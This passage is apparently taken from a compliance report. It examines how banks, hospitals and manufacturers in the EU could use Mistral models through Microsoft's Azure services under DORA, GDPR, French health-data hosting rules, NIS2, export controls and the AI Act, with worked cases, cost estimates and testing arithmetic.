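The bank first has to decide how important this service is. If reading a file by hand takes 15 minutes, the two models replace 10,000 hours of work a year, or about six full-time employees. If the models fail, the bank can fall back on those employees until they move to other jobs. After that, an outage would hold up lending, so the bank should probably treat the service as supporting a critical or important function.

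| What the bank must show | Foundry | Copilot Studio (Medium 3.5 only) | Azure Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers in the register | Microsoft, with Mistral possibly as a subcontractor | Microsoft and Mistral | Microsoft for the platform, and Mistral if it grants a separate licence |
| Countries of processing | Depend on the deployment type | Mistral's contract has to name them | The bank's own sites |
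| Right to audit | Microsoft's terms for financial customers | Mistral's data terms allow one on-site audit a year, after 90 days' notice | The bank mostly audits itself |
| Exit plan | Move to another host | Rebuild the agent and move | Replace the platform, and keep the model only under its own licence |

In Copilot Studio, Mistral's audit terms are a serious obstacle because they allow much less than the "unrestricted" access that DORA requires for critical or important functions. Mistral may offer financial customers better terms in a separate contract, which a bank would need to see before accepting the standard terms.

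Foundry customers have an advantage because Microsoft has an addendum written for DORA. It covers the subcontractors Microsoft calls "Important Providers" and lets a bank end the contract if it disagrees with a material change involving one of them. The bank should ask whether Mistral counts as an Important Provider. Mistral does not host the model in Foundry, but the bank would depend on Mistral to correct the weights.

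Even in Foundry, a Global deployment is hard to reconcile with a contract that names the countries where data is processed. The EU data zone is better, but Microsoft can add regions to it without the notice that DORA requires. A regional deployment comes closest to meeting DORA's rule on location, if Microsoft offers one for the model.

Keeping the pages within a data zone should not cost much more. *Deepening our Partnership with Mistral AI on Azure AI Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2025) listed an earlier version of Document AI at $3 per 1,000 pages for global processing and $3.30 for a data zone. At those prices, the bank's 480,000 pages would cost $1,440 or $1,584 a year. The post also says that no data leaves the Azure region a customer chooses, which cannot be true of global processing.

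Security testing could cause a more awkward conflict. Supervisors require some financial firms to run threat-led penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break into live systems. Under DORA, suppliers of critical services have to take part. But Mistral's conditions in Foundry prohibit penetration testing of its models. Leaving the model out would make the test incomplete, so the bank would do better to ask Mistral for written permission. Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reports that in August the three EU financial watchdogs called for stronger governance of the cyber risks from advanced AI models.

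OCR 4 left preview in October, but Medium 3.5 may still be in preview. In preview terms updated in November 2026, Microsoft writes that previews of generative AI features in Azure "are not intended to be used in production". It adds that preview models may behave unexpectedly and be easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards. DORA requires precise performance targets for critical or important functions, but previews usually have no service-level agreement. A careful bank could therefore start with OCR 4 and leave the summaries to its staff until Microsoft confirms that Medium 3.5 is generally available.

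Switching to another Azure data centre is probably not enough for the exit plan, since Microsoft warns that moving work to a different Microsoft region may not be a valid exit strategy under DORA. Mistral's own service is the obvious alternative, particularly since the company introduced regional endpoints in August (Mistral AI, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, 2026). Testing that service each year on old loan files would give the bank a record to show its supervisor.

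DORA also requires the bank to assess how much it relies on a single supplier. If it already uses Microsoft for email and sign-in, running the models in Foundry increases that reliance. Azure Local reduces the problems with location and auditing, but it probably still belongs in the register because Microsoft supplies the updates and support.

### Hospitals and certified hosts

Under the GDPR, a hospital may process health data only on specific grounds, such as providing care. It remains responsible for what its suppliers do on its behalf and must be able to prove that it complies. Before introducing a model that reads patient records on a large scale, it must normally carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to patients and the measures to address those risks.

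National rules add further requirements. In Germany, section 203 of the criminal code punishes doctors who reveal patients' secrets, and a hospital has to bind outside service providers to confidentiality. Gosign advertises that its Mistral service meets all the section's requirements, including the provider's confidentiality undertaking. A German hospital that buys directly from Microsoft should check that Microsoft has given an equivalent undertaking.

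France requires companies that host health data for others to hold a certificate called HDS (*hébergeur de données de santé*). G_NIUS's *Simplific'Action* (2026), a guide from the French government's digital health service, says the duty begins as soon as a hospital outsources the data. Hosting without a certificate can bring a fine of €45,000 and three years in prison, according to slides by the Agence du Numérique en Santé (2026), which maintains the standard. A hospital that keeps its own patients' data on its own servers is not outsourcing it, so running Medium 3.5 on Azure Local should avoid the requirement.

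Galeon, which makes patient-record software, points out that the HDS certificate covers hosting but not the software, the use of the data or compliance with the GDPR. The certificate also does not protect data from foreign courts. Version 2 of the standard requires hosts to disclose the risk that non-European laws could force a transfer, but hosts with that risk can still be certified. The French Court of Auditors has confirmed that HDS lacks the protections against foreign law found in SecNumCloud, according to Clever Cloud's *HDS Certification and Compliance* (2026). Clever Cloud is a French host that competes with the American clouds, but it is citing an independent body.

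France's Health Data Hub, a research platform that holds the government's largest collection of health data, has used Microsoft's Azure since 2019. The payments news site PYMNTS reports that France's data protection authority refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset because of the reach of US law. The hub will move to the French provider Scaleway early in 2027, according to Pulse+IT's *France moving Health Data Hub to sovereign cloud provider* (2026). Microsoft and Scaleway both have HDS certification, so the certificate cannot have been the deciding difference.

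### A hospital's discharge letters

Suppose a French hospital wants Medium 3.5 to draft the one-page letters that patients take home for their family doctors. The model drafts each letter from the notes on the patient's stay, and a hospital doctor corrects and signs it.

In Foundry, the hospital has to check that Microsoft's HDS certificate covers this exact service. Privacy World (2026), a law blog, explains that the contract must state the certificate's scope and dates, and that the host must give customers a copy. Microsoft's *Health Data Hosting (HDS) France*, an older description, says the certificate applies to Azure services on its list for ISO 27001, a security standard, in four regions: Paris, Marseille, Ireland and the Netherlands. The list of regions may have grown since, but the EU data zone could send a letter to countries outside those four regions, such as Poland or Sweden.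 If the list hasn't changed, the hospital would need a regional deployment in one of the four, which Microsoft may not offer for Medium 3.5.

It is harder to establish which certifications cover a model in preview. Microsoft has also signed up to the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, a set of independently checked data protection commitments. SCOPE Europe's *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (2026), valid until May 2027, lists the Azure services covered, including some for AI. The hospital can rely on that list or the HDS certificate only if it includes the Foundry service that runs Medium 3.5. The hospital should ask for the entry that names this service and for confirmation that it applies to preview models.

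Under the May 2026 terms, the hospital should not send letters to the model in Copilot Studio. Mistral's description of the data excludes health data, and Microsoft called the model experimental. Microsoft forbids personal data and production use for Azure previews labelled experimental. Copilot Studio has separate terms, so this ban may not apply directly, but a hospital that ignored the label would find that hard to defend to its regulator.

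On Azure Local, the hospital avoids most questions about outside hosts, but its own staff have to secure the server and keep the access records. Microsoft's November terms allow customers to process personal data with preview versions of some AI services that run in containers, because the customer controls the environment. That clause does not mention Foundry Local, so the hospital should ask whether it covers Foundry Local's guardrails, which are still in preview.

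Under the US health privacy law HIPAA, a hospital needs a business associate agreement with any supplier that handles identifiable patient information. The agreement limits what the supplier may do with that information. Microsoft automatically includes one in its standard terms for online services. Those terms do not apply to Medium 3.5 in Copilot Studio, so the hospital would need a business associate agreement with Mistral.

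Microsoft's HIPAA commitments may not cover previews in Foundry either. In older terms for a different Azure preview, Microsoft excluded those commitments and advised customers not to use the preview for personal data. It is unclear whether a similar exclusion applies to Medium 3.5. The hospital's lawyers need a written answer before the model processes any letters.

### When the letter writer becomes a medical device

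EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that French software was a medical device because it compared a patient's data with the medicines a doctor wanted to prescribe and could detect dangerous combinations and excessive doses.

A tool that only restates the notes is probably not a medical device. If the hospital asks it to check the new blood thinner against the patient's painkillers, it probably becomes one. The hospital that builds it could then be the manufacturer, which would have to test it, document it and monitor it in use. The rules are lighter for devices that a hospital makes for its own patients, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs.

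A language model can also add a recommendation that nobody requested. It might write "consider reducing the dose" in a letter because many letters in its training data contain such advice. The hospital should instruct the model not to make recommendations, search its drafts for them and keep the search results.

### Manufacturers: secrets, exports and cyber security

A manufacturer's most sensitive data is often trade secrets rather than personal data. EU law protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sending a drawing to a cloud provider under a confidentiality clause does not normally end that protection. But if a competitor later obtains the drawing, the manufacturer has to show a court what steps it took, and contracts and access records are the natural evidence.

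Some designs are also subject to export controls. Under EU rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, sending controlled technology electronically outside the EU counts as an export and may need a licence. An engineer in Stuttgart who pastes a controlled specification into a Global deployment could unknowingly export it to Texas. US rules, which may also apply if the design contains American technology, make an exception for data that stays encrypted until it reaches its intended recipient. The exception is unlikely to help here, because the host has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it.

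NIS2, an EU directive on cyber security, covers many manufacturers with at least 50 employees, including makers of machinery, vehicles, electronics and medical devices. It also covers many hospitals, while DORA's more specific rules take precedence for banks. The details vary by country because national laws put the directive into effect. Companies must manage risks from their suppliers, fix security flaws and plan for interruptions, and their directors must approve the measures. After a significant incident, a company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

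The manufacturer has to send these reports itself. Microsoft points out that NIS2 and DORA place the duty on the regulated company, not its technology provider. If the manufacturer uses Foundry, it needs a contract that requires Microsoft to tell it about an incident in time to report it. At an air-gapped site, its own staff have to notice the attack.

### A plant's quality reports

Suppose a gearbox maker has 400 employees and €150 million in yearly revenue. Its inspectors write 900 quality reports a day, and the company wants Medium 3.5 to find defects that recur on the same machine or in parts from the same supplier. Some reports quote tolerances from a controlled military design.

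Analysing such data on site saves little time, although Microsoft and Mistral list latency, the delay before an answer arrives, among the reasons to do it. If the round trip to a cloud data centre takes 30 milliseconds and the model writes a 200-token answer at 40 tokens a second, the network accounts for about 0.03 seconds of a roughly five-second wait. Medium 3.5 is too slow for a machine that has to stop within milliseconds, even if the model runs on site. A plant has better reasons to run the model on site if its internet connection is unreliable or it needs to analyse large volumes of camera images.

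Export controls are a stronger reason to keep the reports on site. The company could use a European deployment of Foundry for ordinary reports and keep military reports out of it. But it would have to sort 900 reports a day correctly, and one mistake could be a violation. With Copilot Studio, Mistral and its suppliers might also receive a specification, so it is the weakest choice for these reports. Either form of Azure Local keeps the reports on site, as long as nobody sends Microsoft support a log containing text from them.

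The gearbox maker earns about €12.5 million a month, so it would fall below the licence limit for Medium 3.5 if that limit is $20 million, as it is for Devstral 2. It could then run the public weights on its own server without Microsoft. It would have to manage security updates itself, a legal duty under NIS2, but it would have one fewer supplier to assess.

Even with local hosting, the company has to control which employees can see which information. If the model searches every report, a temporary worker who asks about recurring defects could receive the military tolerances. If the worker is a foreign national, that could breach US export rules even inside the factory. The search software therefore has to apply each employee's permissions before it passes any text to the model, and the company should keep a record of what the software passed on.

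### Which uses are high-risk under the AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on particular uses of AI, so the same copy of Medium 3.5 can be part of a high-risk system in one department and an ordinary system in another, regardless of how it is hosted.

| Use | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting income figures from payslips | Probably not, if it only prepares a person's assessment and does not profile the applicant | – |
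| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Drafting discharge letters that a doctor checks | Probably not | – |
| Recommending a diagnosis or treatment | Usually, through medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Finding recurring defects in quality reports | No | – |
| Rating workers on the basis of those reports | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

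An amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier of the two new dates applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks welcomed the extra time but still had to tell customers, from August 2026, when they were dealing with a chatbot.

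The bank's loan summaries are the most difficult case. A summary that lists the applicant's income, debts and missing documents does preparatory work for the officer. If it adds that the applicant "appears to be a moderate risk", it starts to assess creditworthiness. The Act's exception for preparatory tasks also does not cover systems that profile people, which includes evaluating their economic situation. A bank that relies on the exception has to document its reasons.

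Organisations that use a high-risk system, called deployers, must follow the supplier's instructions and assign trained people to oversee the system, with the authority to overrule it. They must monitor how it works, stop using it if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must ensure that any input they control is relevant and representative, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Banks that score credit applicants, and public bodies such as state hospitals, must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using most of the systems the Act lists.

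A bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool on Medium 3.5 would have heavier duties. Because it would be adapting Mistral's general-purpose model for this use, the bank would probably count as the tool's provider as well as its deployer. It would have to manage the quality of its data, write technical documentation, test the tool's accuracy and register it. A bank that buys finished scoring software leaves most of this work to the vendor.

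Even before the postponed rules take effect in 2027, the GDPR restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The bank would have a weak defence if its officer approved whatever the summary suggested.

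### Accuracy, fairness and human checks

A hospital that runs a model securely on its own premises still has to test it, because a letter could still go out with the wrong dose. Running the model locally helps with testing in one respect, since the version stays the same until the hospital changes it.

The bank could start by checking a random sample of the income figures that OCR 4 extracts against the original payslips. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* figures would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if the bank finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. It would need about 300 error-free checks to claim a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1%. With three figures in each of its 40,000 files, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 120 wrong figures a year.

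The bank has to repeat the exercise when the model changes, as OCR 4 did between July and October. It should also calculate the error rate separately for each group of applicants. If 90% of applicants submit domestic payslips with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% submit foreign ones with a rate of 5%, the overall rate is 0.95%. That average looks acceptable even though applicants with foreign payslips face ten times the error rate of the others. A supervisor that asks about discrimination will want the separate figures.

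A human check needs testing too. A doctor who has signed forty good drafts may not read the next one closely. The hospital could put deliberate errors into 50 practice letters and count how many its doctors catch. If they catch 40, and 3% of real drafts contain a serious error, then 0.6% of letters would go out with one, or 120 a year in a hospital that sends 20,000. Counting how often doctors edit the drafts is easier but less informative, because few edits could mean good drafts or inattentive doctors.

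### Who uses Mistral's models

Microsoft and Mistral do not appear to have publicly named any customer of the July 2026 offer by early December, so outsiders have no results to examine. Some customers may have signed up without being named, since regulated companies often need months to approve a supplier.

The best-documented cases involve older Mistral models on Azure. *Introducing Mistral Large 2411*, a December 2024 Microsoft blog post (Sharmichock, 2024), describes a consultation assistant from Doctolib, a large European medical booking service. The assistant transcribes and summarises a consultation in 15 seconds, and Microsoft says it lets doctors spend twice as much time with their patients. The post gives neither the method behind that claim nor the error rate of the summaries. Doctolib also shows that a company can use several clouds at once. It keeps its data with Amazon Web Services,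 according to The Connexion's *France moves to cut reliance on Microsoft for health data*, and has so far resisted calls to move it to a European provider.

The same post gives more figures for Mars, whose RapidRead service helps vets interpret X-rays. Microsoft reports a 38% increase in average precision and a precision of 96.9% on test images. Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct, so it does not show how many problems the system missed. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from Mistral. Microsoft credits the model with analysing the images, while Mark Parkinson of Mars says models such as Mistral's help "restructure data". He adds that radiologists validate everything before it goes into use. The rules for human health data do not cover animal patients, so a hospital can learn more from the radiologists' validation than from the percentages.

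Santé publique France, France's public health agency, has tested a Mistral model for several months to analyse large amounts of data and write summaries faster. Its announcement states aims but reports no measured results.

Banks have bought from Mistral directly. BNP Paribas announced an agreement covering Mistral's models in July 2024, and HSBC announced one in December 2025 under which it would host the models itself. HSBC's agreement suggests that a large bank can obtain the commercial licence that the public terms do not grant. Because both banks dealt directly with Mistral, their agreements are not evidence about getting the models through Microsoft.

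There is less evidence from manufacturing. Mistral has a partnership with Dassault Systèmes, a French design software company with 370,000 customers, according to TechIntelPro. A manufacturer that wants to know how well Medium 3.5 finds recurring defects will have to test it on the manufacturer's own reports, for example by giving it last year's reports and checking whether it finds the faults engineers have since confirmed.
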